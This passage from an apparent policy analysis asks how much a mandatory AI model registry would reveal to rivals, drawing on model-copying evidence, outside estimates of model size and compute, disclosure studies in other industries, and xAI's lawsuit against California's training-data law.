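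Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 less than seven months later. In its technical report, Moonshot describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's, and both models have the same attention mechanism and 61 layers. But Moonshot changed other parts of the design. It raised the number of sub-networks in each layer from 256 to 384 because it found in its own experiments that this lowered the loss at the same compute per token. It halved the number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens with one another, from 128 to 64. The larger number improved the model only slightly and would have raised the arithmetic needed to run it on very long texts by 83%. Moonshot also chose a different learning algorithm, which became unstable at this scale until its engineers devised a fix.

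The French developer Mistral followed in December 2025 with Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Its published configuration is close to DeepSeek's, with about half as many sub-networks, each about twice as large. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM series, switched to latent attention for GLM-5 in February 2026. It also adopted a method that DeepSeek had published less than five months earlier, in which the model attends only to selected parts of a long text. Z.ai reported that latent attention at first did worse than the older mechanism under Z.ai's training method, and the company had to change how the learning algorithm treated those layers before latent attention worked.

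Competitors copied parts of DeepSeek-V3's architecture within about seven to fourteen months, though Moonshot and Z.ai had to run their own experiments to adapt what they copied. All three developers also had to find their own data and chips. At least one competitor then caught up with DeepSeek. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, at 148 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released the month before, at 146, though the margins of error overlap.

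This is good evidence that rivals copy designs but weak evidence about registries, because an open-weight release reveals far more than a registry entry. Moonshot's engineers had the exact dimensions of every layer, working code, a written account of the training method and a finished model to experiment on. An entry in the 2024 format would have disclosed that DeepSeek-V3 was a mixture-of-experts transformer with 61 layers and a notable kind of attention.

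DeepSeek published latent attention and small sub-networks in May 2024, in the report on its previous model, DeepSeek-V2. The large models described above adopted the combination only after DeepSeek-V3 had matched much better-known systems. Perhaps the later developers needed confirmation that the idea worked at full scale, which even a bare registry entry under "notable innovations" could supply. They may equally have been waiting for the better code and documentation that came with DeepSeek-V3, or they may already have had other models in training. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

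### Four months behind

Rivals of the leading closed developers have had no such report to work from, but Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in some fields, including an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and a September estimate of about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

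In the years after GPT-4, the gap between open and closed models narrowed while developers disclosed less. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an online analysis based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that it took more than a year for an open model to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable open model trained to reason at length, appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

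Keeping size, compute and data secret hasn't kept rivals far behind, but the record can't show how much worse off the leaders would have been had they published these facts. If secrecy were what held followers back, the lag should have grown as leading developers disclosed less. But over the same years followers also gained more chips, learned from one another's open releases and could train on the outputs of closed models, all of which would have helped them catch up. Without any secrecy, the gap might have been two months, or it might still have been four.

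The Epoch figures also suggest that followers don't need to match the leader's compute. Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Moonshot trained it with an estimated 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about an eleventh of what Epoch guesses for GPT-5. A developer that had copied GPT-5's compute figure from a leaked registry entry would have planned a far more expensive run than it needed for a similar score.

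Average lag behind the frontier also doesn't show how much a registry entry could help the competitors best able to use it. The previous section found that leaked know-how would most help close rivals with large clusters, and those rivals are already almost level. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 score within half a point of one another, and all three came out within two months in early 2026. When the leaders are this close, even a small piece of know-how could change their order, so the information could still be useful to them.

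### What a public interface reveals

Developers sell access to closed models through programming interfaces, and researchers have used these to infer facts that the developers withhold.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in fees. They also learned GPT-3.5 Turbo's exact width, which OpenAI had not published. Finlayson and colleagues, working independently in the same month, estimated that width at about 4,096. Both teams relied on numerical detail that the interface returned alongside the text. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their interfaces returned, which made this approach much harder.

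Width gives some indication of a model's size but doesn't determine it. The formula in the previous section gives a standard transformer of width 4,096 about 6 billion parameters if it has 32 layers and about 16 billion if it has 80. A mixture-of-experts model of the same width could be many times larger.

Newer methods estimate a model's total size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can work out the answer to a puzzle but not the year in which an obscure bridge opened, so if it knows the year, it must have stored it in its parameters. Studies cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that each parameter holds between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge. Li asked 93 open-weight models of known size 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. A closed model's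 size can therefore be estimated from its score on the same questions.

To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. Half the predictions were off by a factor of 1.48 or less, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. Some errors were larger. The method overestimated an Nvidia model with 70 billion parameters at 490 billion and underestimated Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion.

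For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range is probably too narrow, because the line is based on only two open models above one trillion parameters. Refusals also distort the results. Because a tenfold change in size corresponds to 16 points, a model that declines to answer 5% of the questions it could have got right appears half as large as it is. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which he attributes to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models.

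Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates model size from famous texts instead. Nearly every large training collection includes the same classics, scriptures and founding documents, so how well a model predicts the next word in fragments of them indicates how much it can memorize. The method gives only a minimum size. Applied to closed models, it ranked each developer's products in the expected order. It also suggested that some developers had greatly enlarged their models from one generation to the next while others had kept theirs within a strict size limit. A rival would look for this kind of strategic information in a registry.

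Providers have no easy defence against Li's method because it uses only ordinary answers to ordinary questions. In 2024 they could limit numerical detail without most customers noticing, but to hide a model's size from Li, they would have to make the product less knowledgeable or less willing to answer.

The older outside method, which Li calls inference economics, estimates a model's size from its speed and price. He puts its uncertainty at a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know which chips the provider uses or how many requests it handles together. Combining the two methods would help only a little. If the factor of two also covered 90% of cases and the two methods' errors were unrelated, the combined estimate would still be uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction.

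These methods can also reveal whether a developer has trained a new model or adjusted an old one. Two separately trained models almost never invent the same wrong answer about an obscure fact. Li found that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer in 56% of the cases where both were wrong, which suggests that they share a base. Successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 agreed in fewer than 10% of such cases. That would mean OpenAI had trained each afresh or changed its base substantially, whereas SemiAnalysis claims that the GPT-5 series was built on GPT-4o's base model. Some of Li's comparisons rest on as few as 11 shared errors, so it remains unclear which account is right. Filed parameter counts for successive models would do much to settle the question, and the answer would show rivals how often OpenAI pays for a full initial training run.

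### What chips, power and spending reveal

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute even when its developer doesn't disclose it. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI does this by multiplying the speed of the hardware by the time it was in use, or by calculating the number of operations from the architecture and the amount of training data. When it lacks the facts for either calculation, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

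A rival can roughly estimate the compute used in a training run from the site's power supply. Suppose a developer trains on a site that draws 100 megawatts, and each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, takes 1,400 watts. The site then holds about 71,000 chips. At the 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second assumed in the previous section, 100 days of training would come to about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An outsider can often learn a site's power supply, but has to guess the rest. If the run took between 60 and 120 days, used between half the site and all of it, and got 3 to 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second from each chip, the total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a nearly sevenfold range.

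Spending is a less reliable guide to compute, because it covers much more than the final training run. Wan and colleagues reproduce IBM's breakdown of a $10 million total, which assigns $4 million to data processing, $2 million to the search for good settings, $2 million to the final pretraining run, and $2 million to later training and its experiments. A rival that knew only the total and assumed it all paid for chip time on the final pretraining run would have overestimated that run's compute fivefold.

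When training compute is estimated by counting operations, any error in the model's size causes a proportional error in the estimate. The developer of GLM-4, a forerunner of GLM-5, said it had trained the model on ten trillion tokens. In its working notes, Epoch AI combines that figure with an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters to estimate 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the model had only 100 billion parameters, the true compute would be half as large.

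Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far it trusts them.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Likely |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Confident |
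| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | February to April 2026 | No estimate | |

Compute estimates for closed models get weaker as the models get newer, and the newest models have none. The existing estimates also vary. The table implies that GPT-5 took about an eighth of the compute of Grok 4, while the Epoch newsletter quoted in the previous section put it at roughly a fifth. The previous section rated training compute as the item that would reveal the most new information about the race, and it is also one of the items with the least public information for the newest closed models.

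### What a filed figure would add

The harm a registry does to a developer is therefore limited to the value of what an entry adds to rivals' existing knowledge. This applies to each item separately, and the result differs sharply between open and closed models.

Registering an open-weight model's size and architecture gives rivals no new information, since both are in the files that anyone can download. If the developer has also published the number of training tokens, as Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta had done, rivals can already calculate the compute used for initial training. These developers risk very little by disclosing these numbers in a registry.

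A closed model's entry would add more.

| Item | What outsiders can establish now | What a leaked entry would add |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | A range of about three times either way from stored knowledge, perhaps two from price and speed | The figure to within 10% |
| Active parameters | A rough guess from price and speed | A much firmer estimate of serving cost |
| Training compute | An estimate for some models, none for several of the newest | The figure to within 10% |
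| Token count | Very little, unless size and compute are known | The figure to within 5% |
| Architecture | The general type, plus hints from interfaces and published papers | Confirmation of which unusual ideas the developer used at full scale |

These are the limits of what academics and research institutes have published. A rival developer almost certainly knows more, because it can compare a competitor's prices with its own costs, deals with some of the same suppliers and hires the competitor's former employees, a practice at issue in xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how much more a rival knows, so the table gives only an upper estimate of what a registry entry would add for the most capable readers. A start-up or a foreign ministry would know less beforehand and would learn more from the entry.

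Developers can reply that an official figure is more useful to a rival than an estimate, even a correct one. A rival that knows only that GPT-5.5 has an estimated 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters can't tell whether matching it would be routine or out of reach. With the same number of training tokens and the same share of parameters active, a model at the top of that range would take ten times as much training compute as one at the bottom. Few boards would commit hundreds of millions of dollars based on such a guess, but they might based on a figure the developer had filed under threat of a legal penalty. This argument is strongest for training compute and unusual design choices, which outsiders know least about.

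An accurate figure can encourage or discourage a rival, depending on what the rival believed before. In 2023, anyone who believed that GPT-4 had 17 trillion parameters would have thought it took more than a hundred times the compute that Epoch now estimates. The true number might have encouraged a competitor that had considered the task hopeless, or reassured a government that feared it was too far behind to catch up. DeepSeek's stated training cost set off a strong reaction in early 2025 partly because many people had assumed that a model of that quality must cost far more.

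Developers can also object that a filing may alert rivals to a model before its release. Rivals can't test a model through a public interface until it is public, but the 2024 design has developers register before release. How much warning this gives depends on the deadline. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. An entry due at the end of training could have alerted a rival with access to it seven months ahead, while one due on the eve of release would have given it a day. Seven months is long compared with the average four-month lag of open models, while a day is negligible. A large data centre may give rivals even earlier notice of a big run, since it has to be built and connected to the grid before training starts, but its power supply doesn't reveal the model's design. A government that wants its officials to know about a model well before the public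 does will have to accept that the entry is most valuable to competitors during that period.

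## What compelled disclosure did in other industries

AI developers that publish their figures do so voluntarily, so their experience may understate the harm from a mandatory registry. In other industries, laws have required firms to disclose information. When such a law applies to some firms or facts earlier than others, economists can estimate the effect of disclosure by comparing the two groups, a method they call a natural experiment.

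### The recipe for fracturing fluid

Gas companies break open shale by pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure, and the choice of chemicals can strongly affect how much gas comes out. In Pennsylvania, companies kept their mixtures secret rather than patenting them. From February 2011 they had to report each well's chemicals and concentrations to the state, and from April 2012 they had to post them on a public website, FracFocus. Companies also had to report each well's output, so rivals could see both what a company had used and how well it had worked.

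*Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2018) compared the fracturing mixtures used in 4,862 wells on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. When a company fractured a new well, some of its rivals' earlier mixtures were public and others were still hidden, so the researchers could compare the new mixture with both. New mixtures were slightly more similar to the public ones. Pairs of wells from different companies scored about 0.19 lower than pairs from the same company, and publication closed at most 0.013 of that gap, or about 7%.

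Even that small effect depends on which wells and statistical controls the researchers use. Among the 5.8 million pairs for which they knew both fracturing contractors, the mixtures in later wells resembled public mixtures slightly less than they resembled hidden ones. Sharing a contractor raised similarity by 0.10, so contractors probably spread much more know-how between rivals than the website did.

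Copying productive rivals seems to have helped companies. Wells that resembled those rivals' public wells yielded more gas, with predicted output 29% higher at the 75th percentile of resemblance than at the 25th. Resemblance to the same rivals' hidden wells made no clear difference, which is odd, because a similar mixture should work equally well whether or not the rival's was public. In a later draft, Fetter and colleagues (2021) suggest that the website helped because it also gave each well's location. An engineer could then copy a mixture that had worked in the same kind of shale and adjust the rest of the job to suit it. They don't claim to have proved that disclosure caused the gains.

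Companies also experimented less. Fetter and colleagues counted a mixture as experimental if it was unlike any established group among the previous 1,000 wells. Such mixtures went into 6.6% of wells before public disclosure and 3.8% afterwards. Among the most productive quarter of companies, the share fell from 10.3% to 3.5%, while rivals copied those companies' experiments about ten times as often as before. Developers fear that a registry would likewise lead the best firms to make fewer discoveries because rivals would copy them.

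But the data covered only seven months before disclosure, when the top quarter of companies ran just 11 experiments. The next most productive quarter experimented slightly more after disclosure. The industry was also maturing. Companies in the sample introduced 96 new chemicals in 2012 and only 34 in 2014, and they might have tried fewer new mixtures by then even without disclosure. Steck, a co-author, built a separate model of the industry in which the prospect of learning from rivals sharply reduces investment while the technology is highly uncertain, but has little effect once firms understand it better.

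Companies could still withhold ingredients that they claimed as trade secrets. In *Keeping Invention Confidential*, Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025) studied how companies used this exemption between 2014 and 2018 in states that required them to justify their claims. A federal law of May 2016 strengthened trade secret protection, with the most effect in states where protection had been weak. In those states, the share of wells with a secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points. Wells with secret ingredients were more productive on average, although the law did not clearly raise their productivity. A disclosure law with such an exemption may therefore mostly reveal the least important ingredients.

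### Patent applications, published sooner

Inventors could once keep a US patent application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed in late November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, warning that it would harm inventors and stifle invention.

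Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, found little sign of this. They estimate that the Act brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. They used Europe for comparison, where the patent office had published applications at 18 months since 1977. In their working paper, they matched 316,563 US applications, filed between 1998 and 2003, with European applications for the same inventions. After the Act, later patents cited the US versions 14.7% more over ten years than the European comparison would predict, and the first citations arrived at least a quarter sooner.

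Very similar patents became less alike, while patents in related but more distant areas became more alike. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues take this to mean that inventors avoided duplicating one another's work and built more on what they read. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, a separate test of the same law, also finds less duplication in both the US and European patent systems. If US publication also changed what inventors did in Europe, the European patents are an imperfect comparison.

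Total research seems to have held up or grown. US patenting rose by an estimated 6.2%. Publicly listed firms that had faced longer waits for their patents saw a larger change, and they increased research spending by 4% for every extra 16 months or so of earlier publication. This figure is less secure than the citation result because a US firm's research budget has no matching European budget to compare it with. The estimate instead compares firms in fields where patents took longer to be granted with firms in faster fields, at a time when the dot-com collapse was hitting some fields harder than others.

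Some firms can still lose out despite an overall rise. In *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, a doctoral dissertation on the same law, Valentine (2019) describes how a firm loses lead time when competitors read its applications but gains from reading theirs. The balance could easily differ between a large listed company and a small one with a single good idea.

The Act also did a lot to protect applicants from the effects of disclosure. A granted patent gave them a monopoly on the invention, and they could then claim royalties from anyone who had used it between publication and grant. Applicants who gave up foreign patents could avoid early publication altogether.

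### Drug trials and rivals' failures

A 2007 US law required drug companies to publish detailed results of clinical trials, whether or not the drug worked. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) compares drug projects by how much their developers could learn about rivals before the law. After the law passed, companies suspended more of their ongoing projects and started fewer new ones. They more often took a rival's failure as evidence that their own drug would fail too than as a reason to continue in the hope of winning more of the market. Companies short of money reacted most strongly.

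Fewer projects may mean lost innovation, or money saved on drugs that would never have worked. It is unclear which, because nobody finished testing the abandoned drugs.

The US tightened its rules on reporting clinical trial results again in 2017. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies then reported more results, and reported them sooner after each trial, but took longer to complete the trials. The paper suggests that a company may slow its own work if it expects to learn from others' results. A company might also finish a trial late to delay publishing, because results are due only after the trial ends. Under either explanation, compelled disclosure slowed development, contrary to the fear that it would speed up a race. Chatbot developers may have less reason to wait, because a rival's release can take customers from them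 within weeks.

The drug companies' behaviour also shows how much they value secrecy. UCLA Anderson Review reports that fewer than half of about 4,700 trials completed in 2018 and 2019 had results filed on time, and nearly a third had none. Kao's *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* estimates that approval of a competitor's drug makes a company 13% less likely to report its trial results. Kao's earlier *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (2022) found the same pattern across more and less competitive markets and attributed it to fear of giving knowledge away. These papers measure how competition affects disclosure, so they can't show that disclosure harmed anyone.

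Companies can also comply without revealing much. According to research described by the Rotterdam School of Management, competitive pressure influences when companies report, whether they alter a trial's stated objectives, and how positive their wording is. A developer describing its architecture under "notable innovations" would have at least as much freedom.

### Company accounts

Financial accounts disclose totals such as revenue, costs and profit rather than technical methods, which makes them more like a registry's compute and size figures. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, by Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, studies European size thresholds above which private firms must disclose more, and a reform that made Germany enforce its disclosure rules. Firms forced to publish their accounts innovated less. Other firms benefited from reading those accounts, but not enough to offset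 the loss within the industry, and innovation became more concentrated in a few large companies.

This is the best evidence that disclosing plain numbers can hurt a firm. Rivals can learn from a healthy profit which market is worth entering, even if they learn nothing about how the firm earned it. However, the firms near a size threshold are much smaller than a leading AI developer, and many have only one or two products, so their accounts may reveal the profits of each. A large developer's compute total for one model would be more specific than its accounts, but it wouldn't show whether the model made money.

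Published accounts can also help people outside the industry. Kim and Valentine (2022), in *Corporate Financial Disclosures and the Market for Innovation*, find that other parties sell more patents when public companies disclose more. Evidence from the introduction of EDGAR, the US government's online database of company filings, supports this link. Buyers and sellers can agree on a patent's price more easily when they know more about the companies that might use it.

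### Whose loss?

Rivals used what others revealed in both settings where researchers directly measured copying or citation. The effect on total innovation varied. Gas companies in Pennsylvania experimented less, patenting rose under the 1999 Act, and drug companies ran fewer projects. Legal protection may explain part of the difference, since patent applicants kept a monopoly and gas companies had only the trade-secret exemption. But the studies also measure different things, and a drop in unusual fluid mixtures doesn't necessarily mean a drop in research spending.

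Disclosure can hurt the firm that discloses without hurting society. Suppose three developers each plan to spend $10 million on an experiment that will fail. If the first to run it has to publish the result, the other two save $20 million between them. The first developer has fallen behind its rivals, but nobody has lost anything useful.

Suppose a $10 million experiment has a one-in-five chance of producing a method worth $60 million to its inventor. The expected return is $12 million, so the experiment is worth running. If disclosure lets rivals take a quarter of the method's value, the expected return falls to $9 million and the inventor won't run the experiment. Society, including the rivals who would have copied the method, then loses the chance to benefit from it.

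Pennsylvania's law probably had both kinds of effect, and Fetter and colleagues don't try to estimate the net result. Besides better wells, the gains included cleaner water. IESE, a Spanish business school, reports research showing that water quality improved after states required disclosure, and improved more where public pressure was greater. Those benefits depended on publication, because residents can't use facts they haven't seen to put pressure on a company.

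In AI, the productivity gained by copying a competitor's methods could also be a harm. A gas company that copies a better mixture gets more gas from the same well, which most people would call progress. A developer that copies a better training method also gets more from its chips, but it may make the race closer by catching up. A study that measured only productivity would count the copying as a benefit.

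### Four conditions for AI

How far this evidence applies to a model registry depends on what developers disclose, what protections they have, how old the information is when rivals see it, and who can read it.

| Setting | What firms revealed | What protected them | When others could read it | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracturing fluids | Ingredients and amounts, alongside output | Trade-secret exemption | Typically seven weeks after the well's completion | Public |
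| US patent applications | Full technical description | Monopoly, royalties, opt-out | 18 months after filing | Public |
| Drug trials | Methods and results, including failures | Usually patents on the drug | After the trial | Public |
| Company accounts | Financial totals | Size thresholds | After the financial year | Public |
| 2024 AI registry design | Quantities and a brief description of the architecture | Confidentiality | Before release, for officials | Regulator |

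Disclosure spreads a recipe more easily when the firm can't describe it vaguely. The Cato Institute, summarising a study of the opening of US patent libraries, says the libraries had their strongest effect in chemistry, where a formula is hard to obscure. An AI developer can be vague much more easily than a chemical firm that has to list chemicals and concentrations, for example by describing its model as "a mixture-of-experts transformer with an unusual attention mechanism". Compute, size and token counts are precise, but they describe the scale of a model rather than how the developer built it.

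Quantities can still be useful. Fetter and colleagues also looked at the volume of fluid pumped into each well, and found that predicted output was 16% higher at the 75th percentile of volume than at the 25th. That is a little over half the difference associated with choosing the right rivals to resemble. But companies already know that more fluid goes with more gas, and that more compute makes a better model. The new information in a registry would be how much compute a particular rival had used.

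A registry of released models would also lack the information that drug companies found most useful, because it would leave out abandoned training runs. Developers could copy what had worked for a rival, but the registry would do little to help them avoid repeating its failures.

AI developers resemble the gas companies more than the patent applicants in how they protect their methods. A patent on a training technique would be difficult to enforce because the owner can't see how a rival trains its models. Other industries also rely on secrecy. In a survey of US industrial laboratories cited by Fetter and colleagues, petroleum managers considered secrecy effective for 57% of their process innovations and patents for 37%. If a government published AI architectures without offering developers anything like a patent's monopoly or royalties, the increase in research after the 1999 Act would be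 a poor guide to the outcome.

A trade-secret exemption would give developers some protection, but Cunningham and Kapacinskaite's results suggest they might use it to withhold the details that competitors would want. An exemption for "notable innovations" could easily cover all such details in the architecture entry, leaving the regulator with a list of ordinary features.

Delaying publication protects some items better than others. Frontier training compute doubles about every six months, so a compute figure published after 18 months, as patent applications are, would be only about an eighth of the current frontier, and rivals would learn little from it about the state of the race. Methods can stay useful for longer. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's latent attention 21 months after DeepSeek first described it, so an 18-month delay might not have protected that idea at all. North Dakota uses a shorter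 delay for fracturing data, which it publishes six months after a company fractures the well. In Pennsylvania, resemblance to productive rivals seemed to matter most when the researchers counted only wells from the previous 180 days, but the difference from longer periods was within the margin of error.

Every study described here concerns information that the public could read, whereas the 2024 design would give entries only to the regulator. Pennsylvania offers the closest thing to a test of that difference. Fetter and colleagues began counting experiments there in October 2011, eight months after the state started collecting the recipes, when rivals could still hardly see them. Their figures therefore compare reporting to a regulator with public disclosure. Companies experimented in 6.6% of wells while the recipes were available mostly to the state alone. Without data from before reporting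 began, it is unclear whether reporting to the state had already discouraged some experiments.

The recipes were hard to see mainly because the state was slow and short of staff. Fetter and colleagues found that reports often took 18 months or more to appear in the state's subscription database. Anyone who wanted the paper copies had to file a request and wait three or four weeks for an appointment, and could then read about 25 documents a day. Other officials had borrowed some of the documents. The researchers got the information through right-to-know requests and other means, and their assistants spent about 1,800 hours typing it up. A company competing to build frontier models could easily afford that much labor.

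## What companies have claimed in court, and what judges accepted

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing a law on AI training data, arguing that the law would destroy its trade secrets. A company has to be more specific about harm in a lawsuit than in lobbying against a disclosure rule. It has to identify the information, an opponent can challenge what it says, and a judge decides whether the facts support the claim.

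### What counts as a trade secret

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out California's two-part test: value that comes from secrecy, and efforts by the owner to preserve it. Federal law is similar but also excludes facts that others could readily find out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, adds a further requirement, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). A company must describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field.

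The developer of a closed model can usually show that it tried to keep its information secret. At xAI, all employees sign confidentiality terms, only people who need the datasets know where the company stores them, and their access expires. The developer of an open-weight model can't claim that the model's size or architecture is secret, since both are already public.

Value is harder to establish. xAI relies on a California decision that treated information as valuable if it revealed facts competitors hadn't known, and almost any figure in a registry would meet that standard. Hattingh takes a narrower view in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). He writes that companies can more easily claim specific details, such as a recipe, as trade secrets than general information, because competitors can copy specific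 details directly and learn less from general information.

The table applies the test to five items a registry might record about a closed model. The ratings are judgements, because none of the rulings described below settles the status of any of these items.

| Item | What its secrecy is worth | Likely strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Hides serving and memory costs, which outsiders can already estimate roughly | Weak to moderate |
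| Training compute | Hides the scale of spending, but a rival can't copy it without the chips | Moderate |
| Token count | Hides the amount of data, unless size and compute are public | Moderate |
| List of data sources | Nothing for "the public internet", possibly a lot for an unusual source that others could buy | Strong for unusual sources |
| Training procedure | Hides methods that a rival could use | Strong |

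A developer could easily identify a compute total of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the secret, but it would have to explain how a rival could profit from knowing the number. The value of a training procedure is easier to show, but the developer would have to distinguish its own version from the many published ones. xAI cites a ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, so a developer might be able to protect its mixture of well-known data sources.

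### What California requires developers to post

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The requirement also covers systems released since January 2022.

The court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists twelve topics the developer's summary must cover. Six concern the contents of the datasets: their sources or owners, the number of data points, the types of data, and whether they include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information. The other six are whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, how they serve the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or modified them, when it collected the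 data, when it first used the datasets, and whether it used synthetic data.

AB 2013 covers only part of what a registry would record. Its twelve topics don't include parameter count or training compute, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that developers don't have to disclose architecture either. California does ask about the sources of training data, which the 2024 registry design does not. But California accepts a general range for the number of data points, while the registry would require a nearly exact count.

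The law exempts systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence. As Hattingh points out, it has no exception for trade secrets.

### What xAI said it would lose

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary the next day that it said revealed no secrets. It feared that California would demand more. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the complaint claimed trade secrets in the number of tokens xAI used, the types of data it had selected and the way its datasets served its models. It also claimed any sources "beyond the Internet writ large". In its January motion, xAI claimed the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them.

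The claim about sources rests on a prediction, reported in PPC Land's account of the complaint, that OpenAI would almost certainly acquire an important dataset it lacked if it learned that xAI was training on it, and that xAI would do the same to OpenAI. This is plausible only if the summary names the dataset, OpenAI does not already know about it, and the data is for sale or free to collect. If xAI had an exclusive licence, OpenAI could learn the dataset's name and still be unable to get the data.

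The motion gives legal texts as an example. Many developers would think to get them from court websites, but fewer might use the legal information site Justia or the Government Publishing Office. xAI did not say whether it used either of the last two.

xAI argued that rivals who knew how much data it had could work out what they were missing. But a rival that learned xAI had trained on, say, 20 trillion tokens in total could tell only whether it had more or less data than xAI, not which data it lacked. Separate figures for each type of data, such as 500 billion tokens of legal documents, would give the rival a much better idea of what to look for.

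The claim about cleaning methods involves more valuable know-how, because a developer's filtering rules show which data it thinks improves a model most. But AB 2013 only requires a developer to disclose whether it cleaned or modified its data, and why. Hattingh argues that a company with a new filtering method could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method.

xAI also argued that competitors would benefit from the summaries far more than consumers would. A customer can't tell whether a model trained on ten thousand road maps gives better directions than one trained on a thousand, and would do better to try the product. xAI said its own models had repeatedly topped performance tests despite its late start, and credited its datasets. But xAI began developing models in spring 2023 and released Grok-4 in July 2025, so its success also shows that a well-funded newcomer could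 catch up in little more than two years while leading rivals kept most of their data secret.

California replied that AB 2013 does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). Much of the dispute therefore concerned how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be, and xAI complained that it couldn't tell whether the state wanted 100 words or 100 pages.

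### Why the judge refused an injunction

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He agreed that the company faced a credible threat of enforcement and therefore could sue. He also accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic report in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

But xAI described the AI industry in general and said too little about itself. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. PPC Land reports that xAI never alleged that its own datasets were unique, much larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned by distinctive methods. Bernal concluded that xAI was unlikely to win on the trade-secret claim as presented.

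A company that describes its secret in a public complaint gives it away, but courts can keep such details confidential. xAI's complaint cited orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, that treated training data as highly confidential. xAI could have sought similar protection for a precise description of its datasets. Its lack of detail might mean that its data is much like other companies' data, or only that its lawyers hoped to win without revealing more.

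A company that wants an injunction before trial must show that it will probably win, and Bernal found that xAI had not done so. He didn't decide whether xAI has trade secrets, what they are worth or how much a rival would gain from them, so his refusal to grant the injunction does not prove that disclosure is harmless. xAI can still bring better evidence.

xAI came closer to succeeding on its free speech claim. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give customers information for choosing between AI products. The First Amendment protects commercial speech less strongly, but California must still show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and demands no more than necessary. Bernal rejected the idea that no consumer could use the information, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim. xAI's third argument,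 that the law was unconstitutionally vague, also failed for lack of a fuller record.

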